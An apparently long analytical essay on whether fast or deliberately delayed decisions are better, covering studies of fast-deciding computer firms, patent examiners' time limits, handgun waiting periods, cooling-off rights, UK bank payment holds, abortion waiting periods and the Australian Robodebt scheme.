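Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. He also said armed forces rarely ask for AI tools designed to prevent civilian harm. A program that compared old and new satellite images before each strike might have found the sports field in Minab without slowing the campaign much.

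## Whether faster decisions are worse decisions: firms and patent offices

Drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than others, and American commanders in a hurry bypassed warnings about outdated targets. Both cases suggest that faster decisions are worse ones. But management researchers have mostly found that companies that decide quickly tend to perform as well as slow ones or better. At the US Patent Office, however, the same examiners doing the same job made weaker decisions when they had less time. The two results are compatible, because the company studies measured how a decision turned out for the firm that made it, while a bad patent mainly harms people outside the office that granted it.

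### Eight computer makers

The best-known study of companies is Eisenhardt's *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (1989). In 1984 and 1985 she and her colleagues studied eight makers of small computers, in an industry changing so quickly that information was often out of date. They interviewed 53 people, including the chief executive and all the senior managers at each firm, and traced one or two major decisions per firm, such as whether to develop a new product or form an alliance.

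Four of the firms took six weeks to four months to make these decisions, and the other four took six to 18 months. Eisenhardt gives the averages as 2.8 and 14 months. She counted from the first deliberate step, such as scheduling a meeting, to the commitment to act, so her figures are shorter than the full decision time.

Eisenhardt found that fast decision-makers used more information and considered more options than slow ones, the opposite of what earlier researchers had assumed. The fast teams checked orders, cash, stock and engineering progress every day or week, and they compared several options at once. When a firm she calls Zap was running short of cash, it pursued an alliance, a stock market flotation, bank loans and venture capital at the same time. Its preferred partner withdrew, so it signed with its second choice, and the whole decision took three months. A slower firm, Presidential,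 spent nine months on a single product idea, then needed another five months to find a replacement when that idea fell through.

The slow firms did not use the extra time to think more carefully. At one of them, Alpha, the chief executive worked alone on one product for most of a year, and the whole team opposed it when he presented it. He then made a snap decision to develop a different product that nobody had seriously analysed. Much of this delay produced no new knowledge, like the time a drug application spends unread in a queue.

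Sales were rising at all four fast firms in 1984 and were flat or falling at the slow ones, one of which later went bankrupt. But two of the fast firms were losing money, and Eisenhardt calls the evidence linking speed to performance "tenuous". She warns that snap decisions by an impulsive chief executive might lead to fatal errors. Her conclusions came from these eight firms, so other researchers had to test them elsewhere.

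### What larger studies found

In 1991 Judge and Miller compared the effects of decision speed in different business environments. Like Eisenhardt, they found that considering many options at once was associated with faster decisions, and this held in every environment they studied. Faster decisions were associated with better performance only in fast-changing industries.

The largest of these studies, *Strategic decision speed and firm performance* (Baum and Wally, 2003), used information collected from 318 chief executives between 1996 and 2000. Firms that made strategic decisions quickly later had higher growth and profits. Because the study measured performance after speed, success is less likely to have caused the quick decisions, but good managers may both decide quickly and run profitable firms.

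*The Speed Trap* (Perlow, Okhuysen and Repenning, 2002) follows an internet start-up where each quick decision increased the pressure to make the next one quickly, until the pace itself became a problem. Shepherd (2020) cites the case as one that ended in bankruptcy. One firm cannot show how common this is, but it does show why measuring speed only once can mislead, since a pace that helps a company early on may ruin it later.

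Shepherd describes the research as sparse and its results as conflicting. The economists Bloom, Sadun and Rivkin write that "remarkably little" is known about how chief executives make strategic decisions at all.

### Why company studies may flatter speed

Most of this evidence comes from executives describing their own companies. Executives who know how a decision turned out may remember a success as quick and bold and a failure as muddled. To guard against this, Eisenhardt interviewed several people about each decision, asked them what they did and when, and had two researchers at every interview. These methods probably produced reliable dates, but they give less protection against hindsight when executives judge whether a decision was good.

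The samples also leave out some of the worst outcomes. Eisenhardt could not interview companies that a rash decision had already destroyed, and companies that failed during Baum and Wally's study could not report their later profits. Slow companies fail too, so it is unclear how much this distorts the comparison. But if hasty decisions more often cause sudden collapse and slow ones gradual decline, surveys of surviving companies will make speed look safer than it is.

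Researchers seldom measure the quality of decisions. According to *Fast and high quality decision making*, earlier work mostly studied the causes of speed and the causes of quality separately. Growth and profit are poor measures of decision quality because they depend on many things besides one decision.

In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues measured quality more directly in an experiment that gave 758 management consultants realistic business tasks. Some of the consultants had help from GPT-4, a much weaker model than those of 2026. On most tasks, the consultants with AI worked about 25% faster and produced better answers. On one task, which the researchers had chosen because the AI would mislead people, those using it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. The consultants could not easily tell whether the AI would help or mislead them on a given task.

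### Good for the company, bad for others

Even a perfect measure of profit would leave out harm to anyone outside the company. Leaded petrol made money for decades, so selling it was a good decision by the standards of these studies, even though the exhaust harmed the people who breathed it.

Eisenhardt's explanation of why speed worked makes this gap more important. The fast firms could act quickly because they soon saw the effects of what they did. If a new product failed, orders fell within days and the managers changed course. Their detection time, in the terms used for the billing office, was short. But the managers were watching their own firms' orders, cash and stock, which would not have revealed an injury to a stranger. A company can therefore be very slow to correct decisions that hurt others even if it very quickly corrects those that hurt itself.

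These studies show that fast decisions are not necessarily bad for the organisations that make them. They provide almost no evidence about whether slowness protects society, because that claim concerns harm to outsiders. The Patent Office is a better test of that claim.

### Patent examiners with less time

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for up to 20 years. To qualify, an invention must be new and not an obvious step from what people already knew. If a patent office grants a patent that fails these tests, the owner can charge higher prices, demand fees from other inventors or sue competitors, and the public gets nothing in return.

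An American patent examiner spends an average of 19 hours on an application, including reading it, searching for earlier inventions and answering the applicant's arguments. The law presumes that the application is valid, so an examiner who cannot find and explain a fault must grant the patent. The drug law that Frances Kelsey worked under had a similar default. Under such a rule, a lack of time should lead to too many approvals, because refusing takes more work than approving.

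The law professors Frakes and Wasserman used examiners' promotions to test this in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017). The office gives examiners fewer hours per application each time they move up a pay grade, because it assumes senior staff work faster. Each promotion cuts the allowance by 10 to 15%, and it falls by about half between grades GS-7 and GS-14. Supervisors assign applications largely at random among examiners in the same technical field, so promoted examiners don't receive easier cases.

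Frakes and Wasserman collected data on 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 and decided by July 2012, and matched them with the grades of about 9,000 examiners. In its simplest form, their model is

$$G_{ait} = \gamma_i + \lambda_t + \beta_{\text{grade}} + \varepsilon_{ait}$$

Here $G_{ait}$ is 1 if examiner $i$ granted application $a$ in year $t$, and 0 otherwise. The term $\gamma_i$ measures how lenient that examiner usually is, $\lambda_t$ accounts for anything that affected the whole office that year, and $\varepsilon_{ait}$ covers everything else. The coefficient $\beta_{\text{grade}}$ is the change in the chance of a grant as the same examiner moves from GS-7 to a higher grade.

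| Grade | Hours for an application in artificial intelligence | Rise in grant rate since GS-7, in percentage points | The same, adjusted for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13 with some power to sign alone | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

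Examiners granted 68% of all the applications, so a rise of 10 to 19 points is large. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had as many hours as those at GS-7, the office would issue about 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year.

### Whether time was really the cause

Promotion changes more than the number of hours. Examiners gain experience, earn more and, at the top grades, can approve applications without a supervisor's signature. Any of these might make them more lenient.

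Experience does not explain the pattern well. Grant rates jumped at each promotion but eventually fell as examiners stayed in the same grade. After nine years at GS-14, examiners granted patents at a rate more than five points lower than when they first reached it. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners gradually learn to find faults more efficiently, until the next promotion takes away some of their time. Pay doesn't explain it either, because pay rises within a grade, which left examiners' hours unchanged, did not make them steadily more lenient.

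Looser supervision is harder to rule out. Grant rates also rose at the lower grades, where the rules on supervision stay the same, but supervisors may informally check less once they trust someone. The kinds of objection examiners raised are better evidence. To show that an invention is obvious, an examiner must usually find several earlier documents and explain why a skilled person would have combined them, which takes a long time. These objections fell most as hours were cut. An examiner who had become careless would have less reason to drop the slowest objections in particular.

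This is not a true experiment, because examiners were not promoted at random. The results for the early grades are especially uncertain, since most examiners pass through them within a year. But the comparison is far stronger than one between fast and slow companies, which differ in many ways besides speed.

### Whether the extra patents were worse

A higher grant rate is not necessarily a mistake, since examiners with plenty of time might reject good inventions. Frakes and Wasserman checked this using about 172,000 American patents whose inventors had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices use similar standards but spend more on each application. Both offices approved 44% of these inventions. The share was seven percentage points lower for patents granted by GS-14 examiners than for those granted by GS-7 examiners.

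Frakes and Wasserman's figures imply that the extra patents make up roughly a quarter of what a GS-14 examiner grants. To cause the seven-point drop in the average, they must have been about 27 points less likely than the others to succeed at both foreign offices. This rough calculation assumes that inventors who apply abroad are typical, but it suggests that many of the extra patents were weak. Not all of them were errors, since some passed both foreign offices.

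In an earlier version of the paper, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) found that owners were also less likely to pay to renew patents granted under tighter limits. Renewal is a less useful test here because it shows what a patent is worth to its owner, and an invalid patent that lets a company overcharge its customers is well worth renewing.

There is little sign that rushed examiners wrongly reject more patent applications. According to a review of the research on Jotwell, a legal scholarship site, applicants were no more likely to appeal when a rushed examiner rejected them.

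### Check first or correct later

Quick examination might still be sensible if bad patents are easy to correct. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, made this argument in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2001). Most patents are never used, and very few are ever licensed or disputed in court. Lemley concluded that letting courts look closely at the few that matter was cheaper than examining every application thoroughly.

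Lemley had to guess how much doubling examiners' hours would reduce the number of patents and the cost of lawsuits, and he assumed 10% for each. Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, estimated reductions of 27% and 44%, respectively. They found that applications handled by GS-14 examiners led to 78% more lawsuits than those handled by GS-7 examiners. The larger number of patents would explain an increase of only about a third, so each patent also seems to have led to more lawsuits on average.

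| Effect of doubling examiners' hours | Millions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Extra staff costs | −660 |
| Fewer lawsuits | +491 |
| Fewer challenges before the Patent Office's own tribunal | +112 |
| Lower legal fees for applicants, from fewer rounds of argument with examiners | +301 |
| Net saving | +244 |

The result is less certain than the total suggests. Without the saving on applicants' legal fees, the costs would exceed the benefits. The estimated saving on lawsuits also varies widely, from $432 million to $2.3 billion a year before adjusting for the delay, depending on how much money is at stake in a typical case. A writer in Jotwell questions whether the office could hire enough good examiners at the assumed cost. The University of Akron's *Using Economic Models to Evaluate the Efficacy of U.S. Patent Examination* adds that studies of this type cannot predict how applicants would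 respond to a new system. Applicants who expected closer scrutiny might, for example, claim less initially.

But the calculation counts legal fees and leaves out the main harm to outsiders, which is the higher prices that customers pay and the inventions that competitors abandon. This omission matters a great deal for "secondary" drug patents, which Frakes and Wasserman studied in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (2020). These patents cover features such as a pill's coating or dose instead of its active ingredient. They can delay cheap generic copies, so patients may pay more for drugs because an examiner had too little time.

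Courts correct only the patents that somebody challenges. A small company that receives a threatening letter may pay the fee or drop its product, and then no court reviews the patent. Only about 4% of filed cases reach trial, on average 28 months after filing. The rest often end in a settlement that leaves the patent in force. A court can cancel a bad patent at any time in its life, so there is in theory a long time to correct the mistake, but few of the people it harms can afford to challenge it.

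### Slow and hasty at once

An application often takes several years to get through the Patent Office, but the examiner works on it for only 19 hours, so the review is hasty despite the long wait.

With a fixed budget, giving each application more hours would make the queue longer. Longer waits also do harm, because companies hesitate to license or build on an invention while its legal status is uncertain. Frakes and Wasserman cite an estimate that one more year of waiting would cost the world economy close to $12 billion. Hiring more examiners could allow the office to decide sooner while spending longer on each application.

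## Waiting periods and rights to cancel: what tests of deliberate delay found

Some laws deliberately impose a delay to give people time to change their minds. A waiting period is a compulsory delay between asking for something and receiving it. A cooling-off right lets a buyer cancel a deal within a fixed time after making it, and has no effect unless the buyer uses it. Governments introduced and repealed these laws at different times in different places, so researchers can measure the effects of the delay, which they can rarely do when a committee is slow.

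### Handgun waiting periods

Anger and despair often pass within days, so making people wait for a handgun might prevent some murders and suicides. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, tested this with every change in American state waiting-period laws between 1970 and 2014. Forty-four states (counting the District of Columbia) had a wait at some point in those years, typically of two to seven days. The researchers compared the change in gun deaths in states that adopted a wait with the change in other states over the same years. Their model is

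$$r_{st} = \alpha_s + \lambda_t + \beta W_{st} + \gamma B_{st} + \delta' X_{st} + \epsilon_{st}$$

Here $r_{st}$ is the logarithm of the death rate in state $s$ and year $t$. As in the patent study, $\alpha_s$ and $\lambda_t$ adjust for lasting differences (here between states) and for the year. $W_{st}$ is 1 if the state had a waiting period, $B_{st}$ is 1 if it required background checks, and $X_{st}$ covers factors such as poverty, alcohol consumption and the age of the population. For gun homicides, $\beta$ was −0.186. Since $e^{-0.186} \approx 0.83$, that means about 17% fewer gun homicides, or 36 fewer a year in an average state. The published standard error gives a 95% range of roughly 5 to 28% for this reduction.

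A state that chooses to adopt a waiting period may be changing in other ways too. The Brady Act, a federal law, provided a natural experiment because it imposed waits on some states that had not chosen them. From February 1994 it required a background check on anyone buying a handgun from a licensed dealer, with a five-day wait to allow time for it. Many states already had a wait or could check buyers instantly, so the act created new waiting periods in only 19. These ended in November 1998, when a national instant check replaced them. For this episode too, Luca and colleagues estimated a fall of about 17% in gun homicides.

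| Change in deaths linked to a waiting period | State laws, 1977–2014 | The same, allowing each state its own long-term trend | Brady Act, 1990–1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun homicides | −17% | −12% | −17% |
| Other homicides | −3% | −3% | −7% |
| Gun suicides | −7% | −1% | −6% |
| Other suicides | −1% | +5% | +2% |

The fall in gun homicides is statistically significant in every version of the model, and there is no sign that killers switched to other weapons. The evidence for a fall in gun suicides is weaker, because the effect disappears once the model allows each state to have its own existing trend in suicides. Suicides by other methods then also seem to increase.

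Luca and colleagues estimated that waiting periods prevented about 750 gun homicides a year in the 17 states that had them in 2014, and that extending them to the rest of the country would prevent another 910. Both numbers depend on the 17% estimate. With the range above, the 750 figure could be from about 200 to well over 1,000.

### Reasons to doubt the 17%

The Brady Act introduced background checks and waiting periods at the same time in most of the 19 states, so their effects are hard to separate. The simplest version of the model leaves out background checks and estimates a fall of about 10% in the Brady years, which could easily be due to chance. In 2000, Jens Ludwig and Philip Cook studied the same act and found no clear effect on homicide. Luca and colleagues classified 16 states differently, and attribute their clearer result to this more accurate record of which states had gained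 a waiting period.

The estimate also depends on large states such as Pennsylvania and Florida, and it shrinks when every state counts equally. The researchers acknowledge that they could not account for everything that affected violence, including changes in policing and drug use.

Later work on homicide mostly found smaller effects. In *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, Schell, Smart and colleagues (2024) used deaths from 1979 to 2019 to estimate the effects of ten kinds of gun law together. Five years after a state adopted a waiting period, gun homicides were 1% lower than expected, with a 95% range from 13% lower to 14% higher. Their method assumes that no single gun law is likely to change deaths by more than about 20%, which pulls large estimates towards zero. Even so, the two studies' ranges overlap only for reductions of about 5 to 13%.

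Another test came in late 2012, when many Americans expected stricter gun laws after President Obama's re-election and the Sandy Hook school shooting, and bought guns while they could. In *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership, and Homicides*, Koenig and Schindler (2023) found that handgun sales rose less in states that prevented immediate purchase, probably because fewer people there bought on impulse. Homicides over the same months were about 2% lower in those states. The reduction was mainly in domestic killings, according to Tilburg University (2021), where Schindler works. This is good evidence that delay filters out impulsive buyers, though the surge in sales lasted only six months and the fall in homicides was small.

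### Suicide and the current state of the evidence

Research since 2017 has made the evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides stronger than the evidence that they reduce murders, the reverse of what Luca and colleagues found. A study by the economist Griffin Edwards and colleagues, summarised in Rohan (2018), found 2 to 5% fewer gun suicides and no effect on homicides. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* describes work by Arnold and Priestley (2025), who found 5% fewer gun suicides and 2% fewer suicides in total. The effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period, which would be expected if people near the border can get a gun more easily.

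Two studies from 2026 report larger effects. One, in *JAMA Network Open*, linked waiting periods to 13% lower rates of gun suicide, according to Psychiatric News' *Requiring Handgun Permits, Waiting Periods, and Licenses for Concealed Carry*. The other, Hadah, Compta and Saffouri's *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.*, used county records from 1959 to 2019 and found that the rate fell by 12%, or 0.92 deaths per 100,000 people. Longer waits had larger effects.

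Some of the results from Hadah and colleagues are hard to believe. When states repealed their waits, gun suicides rose by 4.5%, but suicides by other methods rose by 12.6%. Easier access to guns should not make people more likely to kill themselves by other methods, so something else was probably going wrong in those states. The estimates for separate groups also don't fit the total. A fall of 14.4 deaths per 100,000 among white people, who are most of the population, would lower the overall rate by far more than the estimated 0.92.

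Researchers also disagree about who benefits. Hadah and colleagues found the largest effects among people over 55. In *Age and Suicide Impulsivity* (2023), Donohue, Cai and Ravi found the largest effects among people aged 21 to 34, whose gun suicides fell by 6.1%. They argue that young adults are more impulsive, and suggest that the usual statistical method inflated earlier estimates.

The evidence has improved since 2005, when a review of seven studies found too little to judge waiting periods. The research organisation RAND (2026) drew on 207 studies for the last scheduled edition of its review of American gun laws. According to Napoletano's *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (2026), RAND found moderate evidence (its highest rating is "supportive") that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides, and limited evidence that they reduce total suicides and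 gun homicides. The Second Amendment Foundation's *Billionaire-funded 5th edition of RAND's gun policy report* accuses RAND of serving the anti-gun views of the foundation that pays for the work. The funding is a reason to read the review carefully, but it doesn't show that its findings are wrong.

It seems plausible that waiting periods reduce gun suicides by around 5%. Americans commit about 27,000 a year, so a nationwide fall of that size would mean more than 1,300 fewer. The effect cannot be very large, because most people who shoot themselves use a gun that has been in the house for some time. A wait also doesn't stop everyone who buys a gun to kill themselves. In 1999 Garen Wintemute and colleagues reported that, when California had a 15-day wait, Californians who had just bought a handgun were 57 times as likely as other people to kill themselves with a gun in the first week.

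Gun-rights groups object that someone in danger, such as a woman whose former partner is threatening her, may need a gun today. That is a real drawback of delay, but nobody knows how often it arises. Napoletano notes that RAND found major gaps in the research on defensive gun use.

### What the courts decide

American courts are judging gun waiting periods mostly by history rather than by their effects. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required modern gun laws to fit the country's historical tradition of regulation, so a law that saves lives can still be unconstitutional.

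Maine adopted a 72-hour wait for gun purchases after a gunman killed 18 people in Lewiston in 2023. A federal judge blocked the law in February 2025, but an appeals court ruled in April 2026 that it was probably constitutional because it slows a purchase without preventing anyone from owning a gun. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October, according to WGAN's *U.S. Supreme Court Declines to Hear Appeal of Maine 72-Hour Waiting Period* (2026), so the law remains in force while the lawsuit continues.

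Another appeals court had reached the opposite conclusion about New Mexico's seven-day wait. The court treated cooling-off periods as a burden on the right to acquire a gun, with no historical basis (quoted in Huffman, 2026, *Waiting Periods Ruled Unconstitutional*). In November 2026 New Mexico's attorney general agreed to stop enforcing the law (Edwards, 2026, *New Mexico AG Agrees to Broad Injunction Against Gun Waiting Period*). Florida's government also concedes that its waiting period is unconstitutional, but a federal judge has refused to let the state drop it on that basis (Charles, 2026, *This State Admitted Its Gun Law Violated the Second Amendment*). If more waiting periods end this way, researchers will have new repeals to study.

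### Three days to cancel a sale

Since 1974, a rule of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, has given people three business days to cancel many purchases made at home. The agency was worried about door-to-door sellers using high-pressure tactics on buyers who could not walk away as they could in a shop. The seller must hand over a cancellation form and tell the buyer aloud about the right to cancel.

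In 2014, the law professor Jeff Sovern published a survey of businesses whose customers had a right to cancel. Very few buyers cancelled. Among sellers who gave only written notice, 53% reported no cancellations, compared with 27% of those who also told buyers about the right orally. Sovern concluded that a right disclosed only in writing gives consumers mostly illusory protection.

The obvious explanation is that people don't read the form. A buyer who does read it still has to decide within three days that the purchase was a mistake, fill in the form and send it to a salesperson who was recently in their home. If the buyer does nothing, the sale stands, much as a new drug in 1960 won approval if the FDA did nothing for 60 days. Three days may also be too short for a fault to appear. In that time, a homeowner can find out that another firm charges half as much for a new roof, but not that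 the roof will leak.

The gap between 53% and 27% could come from the size of the sellers rather than from any effect of speaking to buyers. The survey counted sellers with no cancellations, and a business with few customers is more likely to have none. If 1% of buyers cancel, however they learn of the right, a seller with 63 customers has a 53% chance of seeing no cancellations, and one with 130 customers has a 27% chance. The gap could therefore appear if the sellers who gave spoken notice were about twice as large as the others. It is still plausible that spoken notice helps, but an experiment that assigned the type of notice at random would be much better evidence.

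Defenders of the right to cancel reply that counting cancellations misses the law's main benefit. A seller who knows buyers can cancel has a reason to avoid lying to them or pressing them too hard. Buyers would then have little to regret, so a successful law would produce very few cancellations.

A survey of cancellations cannot rule out that the right to cancel deters bad sales practices, because cancellations would be low whether the right improved sellers' behaviour or everyone ignored it. Distinguishing the two would require comparing sales tactics or complaints in places with and without the right. I find the deterrence argument only partly convincing, because the threat of cancellation comes from buyers who know about the right, and a dishonest seller can weaken it by handing over the form without explaining it.

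Lawmakers could reverse the default, so that a sale takes effect only if the buyer confirms it after three days. That would turn the cooling-off right into a waiting period and protect people who forget to send the cancellation form. But it would also add work for every satisfied customer, and some would lose a purchase they wanted because they forgot to confirm it.

### Holding suspicious bank payments

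British bank transfers used to take up to three working days. In 2008 the banks introduced Faster Payments, which usually delivers money within seconds. This was convenient, but it also helped criminals who trick people into sending them money, for example by pretending to be the victim's bank or a builder owed for work. Once the money arrives, the criminals can move it through several accounts within minutes.

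Instant payment shortened the time available to correct this kind of fraud, which already existed. A victim who became suspicious the same evening could once have asked the bank to stop the transfer, but now the money has probably gone by then. Customers of British banks lost about £450 million to such fraud in 2024, according to UK Finance, the banks' trade association.

Until 30 October 2024, the law required banks to complete a payment by the end of the next working day, which left them little time to investigate suspected fraud. A bank with reasonable grounds for suspicion may now hold a payment for up to four working days while it contacts the customer or the police. It must tell the customer about the delay and pay any interest or charges that result from it.

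There is no good estimate of what these holds achieve. Losses in the first half of 2025 were £257.5 million, 12% more than a year earlier, but they might have risen further without the holds. The comparison is also hard to interpret because, three weeks before the holds began, the regulator started requiring banks to refund most victims up to £85,000, which gave banks a much stronger reason to stop frauds by any means.

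In principle, a hold on suspicious payments should protect people better than a right to cancel, because it does not rely on the victim to notice the fraud. Most customers never experience a hold. But fraudsters coach their victims to tell the bank that the payment is for a relative or a new kitchen, and a victim who believes the fraudster may still do so four days later. A call from the bank explaining how the fraud works may protect the victim more than the delay does.

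### People who have already decided

Some American states require a woman to wait between counselling and an abortion. Supporters argue that some women will reconsider if they have more time. In 2015 Tennessee introduced a 48-hour wait and required in-person counselling, so women had to visit a clinic twice. Jason Lindo and Mayra Pineda-Torres compared Tennessee with other states and estimated that the law increased the share of abortions in the second trimester by roughly 60%. The law delayed many abortions by much more than two days, because a second visit meant another appointment, journey and day off work. Later abortions cost more and carry a higher risk of complications, although the risk remains low. Tennessee has since banned nearly all abortions.

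A 2021 study by the economist Caitlin Myers is probably the best evidence on why abortion waiting periods have an effect. She compared laws in many states, separating those that required two visits from those that allowed the counselling by phone, post or internet. Two-visit laws increased second-trimester abortions by about 19%, reduced abortions overall by about 9% and increased births by about 1.5%. Laws that imposed a wait without the extra visit had little measurable effect.

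Both kinds of law gave women time to reflect, but only the kind that required an extra journey reduced abortions, so the journey is a better explanation than reflection. The additional births are not evidence that the wait improved anyone's decision, though people who oppose abortion may welcome them. Most of the women had presumably thought it through before they contacted the clinic, so the law delayed them without giving them anything new to consider.

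### When a delay helps

A delay can improve a decision only if something changes in the meantime. An impulse to shoot someone may fade within days, or a bank may discover that a payment meant for a builder is going to a stranger's account. Someone who decided weeks ago, or who still believes a fraudster, will probably make the same choice after the wait.

An automatic delay also helps because the people who most need more time are often the least likely to ask for it. Someone in a rage does not request a waiting period, and a buyer under pressure from a seller may never read the cancellation form. Stock exchanges also halt trading automatically, so no trader has to ask for a pause.

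But an automatic delay makes many people wait for the sake of a few. Whether that is worthwhile depends on a comparison:

share of people whose harmful decision the delay prevents × harm prevented each time > average cost of waiting per person

Americans buy roughly nine million handguns a year. If waits everywhere prevented 1,300 suicides a year, about 7,000 buyers would have to wait for each life saved. Waiting a few days does little harm to a hunter or collector, so the policy looks worthwhile unless it also leaves a few people defenceless against an attack. The same delay can do much more harm when the problem gets worse with time, as with a pregnancy or an illness.

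A selective delay can reduce this burden, which is why banks are allowed to hold only suspicious payments. It works only if someone can recognise a dangerous case in advance. A gun dealer usually can't tell which customer is suicidal, so a handgun waiting period has to apply to nearly every buyer.

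## Robodebt: an automated state decision that took years to stop

In 2016 the Australian government removed the delay caused by staff checking whether people on welfare had been paid too much. Unlike a waiting period, this delay was not deliberate. The government's automated scheme for recovering benefits, known as Robodebt, ran from July 2015 to November 2019. According to the Federal Court judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the government claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people without a proper legal basis and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

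### How averaging produced false debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared the earnings people had reported with their tax records. Those records often gave only a total for the year, so a computer divided the total equally among the fortnights, a method called income averaging. If the average was higher than what a person had reported, the department asked for an explanation and demanded money back if it didn't get one.

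Take a worker who earns A$26,000 between July and December, then loses the job and claims benefits for the second half of the tax year. She truthfully reports no income for those 13 fortnights. Averaging gives

A$26,000 ÷ 26 fortnights = A$1,000 a fortnight

so the computer treats her as having earned A$13,000 while on benefits. Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, a simplified version of the real rules. The system would then cut her entitlement by A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights and demand A$5,850, plus a 10% penalty. She owes nothing.

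The average is also A$1,000 a fortnight too low for the first half of the year, but she was not claiming benefits then, so that error does not reduce the debt. People claim benefits mainly when they earn little, so averaging tends to err against them. Uneven earnings are also common. In 2014 nearly 40% of Australian casual workers did not work the same hours each week, according to The Conversation's *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

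People could avoid a debt by proving what they had earned each fortnight. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a blog post that reproduces the overview of a later public inquiry, explains why many did not. The department wrote to addresses that were sometimes years out of date, and in its 2015 pilots only about 40% of people got in touch. It deliberately left the compliance team's phone number out of its letters so that people would respond online. It wanted evidence of earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some people logged on and confirmed a correct yearly total without being warned that the department would then average it.

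### From 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week

For years before Robodebt, the department compared its files with tax records only to choose cases for staff to review. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, picking those with the largest discrepancies. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, asked the employer for exact pay details. Officers used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the person's agreement.

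From September 2016 the automated system sent out 20,000 notifications a week, about 52 times the old rate. This somewhat exaggerates the change, because not every notification led to a debt and the department did not keep up that pace. Figures in the Australian Government's response to the inquiry add up to about 1.15 million reviews over the whole scheme, or roughly 260,000 a year, so the lasting rate was about 13 times the old one.

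The original plan was for 866,857 reviews, which would have taken staff 43 years at their old pace. The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, and the savings depended on keeping staff out of the process.

The human decision to automate was quick. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), officials submitted the proposal to the social services minister on 12 February 2015, and a Cabinet committee approved it 41 days later, on 25 March. The full online system launched 18 months after that, but the department did not properly evaluate its pilots in that time. It had planned to test the screens on users in 2017, after the launch.

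### Early warnings and a late response

Government officials knew about the defect before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no new law was needed.

| Date | Warning | What the government did |
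|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Its own lawyers doubt that averaging is lawful | Goes ahead without changing the law |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | Newspapers report false debts, and welfare groups complain | Pauses the online system in January but defends the scheme |
| March 2017 | Terry Carney, a tribunal member, gives the first of five rulings against averaging | Does not appeal, and continues |
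| June 2017 | A Senate committee recommends putting the scheme on hold | Continues |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice finds averaging impermissible | Leaves the advice in draft |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers find no legal basis for a debt under challenge in court | Recalculates that debt as zero and plans to consult the Solicitor-General |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, one of its most senior lawyers, rejects averaging | Stops raising debts on averaging alone on 19 November |

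The public noticed the harm quickly. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles grievances against the government, received 331 complaints about the system between November 2016 and March 2017, according to an answer published by the Parliament of Australia. By January 2017 the errors were national news. The detection time was about four months from the full launch, or about 18 months from the first manual version in July 2015, and the response time was nearly three years.

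The Ombudsman's investigation, which began in January 2017, slowed the response. *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2017) criticised the system's usability and the department's planning and testing. But the Ombudsman also concluded that the system's debts were accurate on the information available and that its rules reflected the law. Officials at Social Services had first withheld the 2014 advice from the Ombudsman, then handed it over with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that one of them had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

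The online system resumed, and ministers cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. A pause to check leaded petrol had similarly ended with an official clearance in the 1926 report. In April 2019, seven months before the scheme ended, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported "significant progress" on its recommendations.

The tribunal that heard appeals against the debts correctly rejected averaging much sooner. Murphy counts about 29 decisions against it by 30 May 2017. The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* records a minister later telling Parliament that the inquiry had found 424. But each decision cancelled only one person's debt, and the tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, so other people could not learn from them. Human Services obeyed each ruling but went on averaging for everyone else. If it thought the tribunal was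 wrong, it could have appealed and obtained a ruling on the whole method.

Carney also published an article criticising the scheme. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* recounts that Carney's article and another tribunal ruling led Social Services to seek the outside legal advice of August 2018. Pressure finally worked when two people went to the Federal Court. Madeleine Masterton began her case in February 2019, according to Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her. The government recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a judgment. In the second case, Deanna Amato's, it consented on 27 November 2019 to a declaration that her debt was invalid.

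### Paying people back

In May 2020 the government announced refunds after the Solicitor-General advised that it was bound to lose part of a class action by other recipients. It also cancelled unpaid debts. It then settled the class action for A$112 million, and a court approved the settlement in June 2021.

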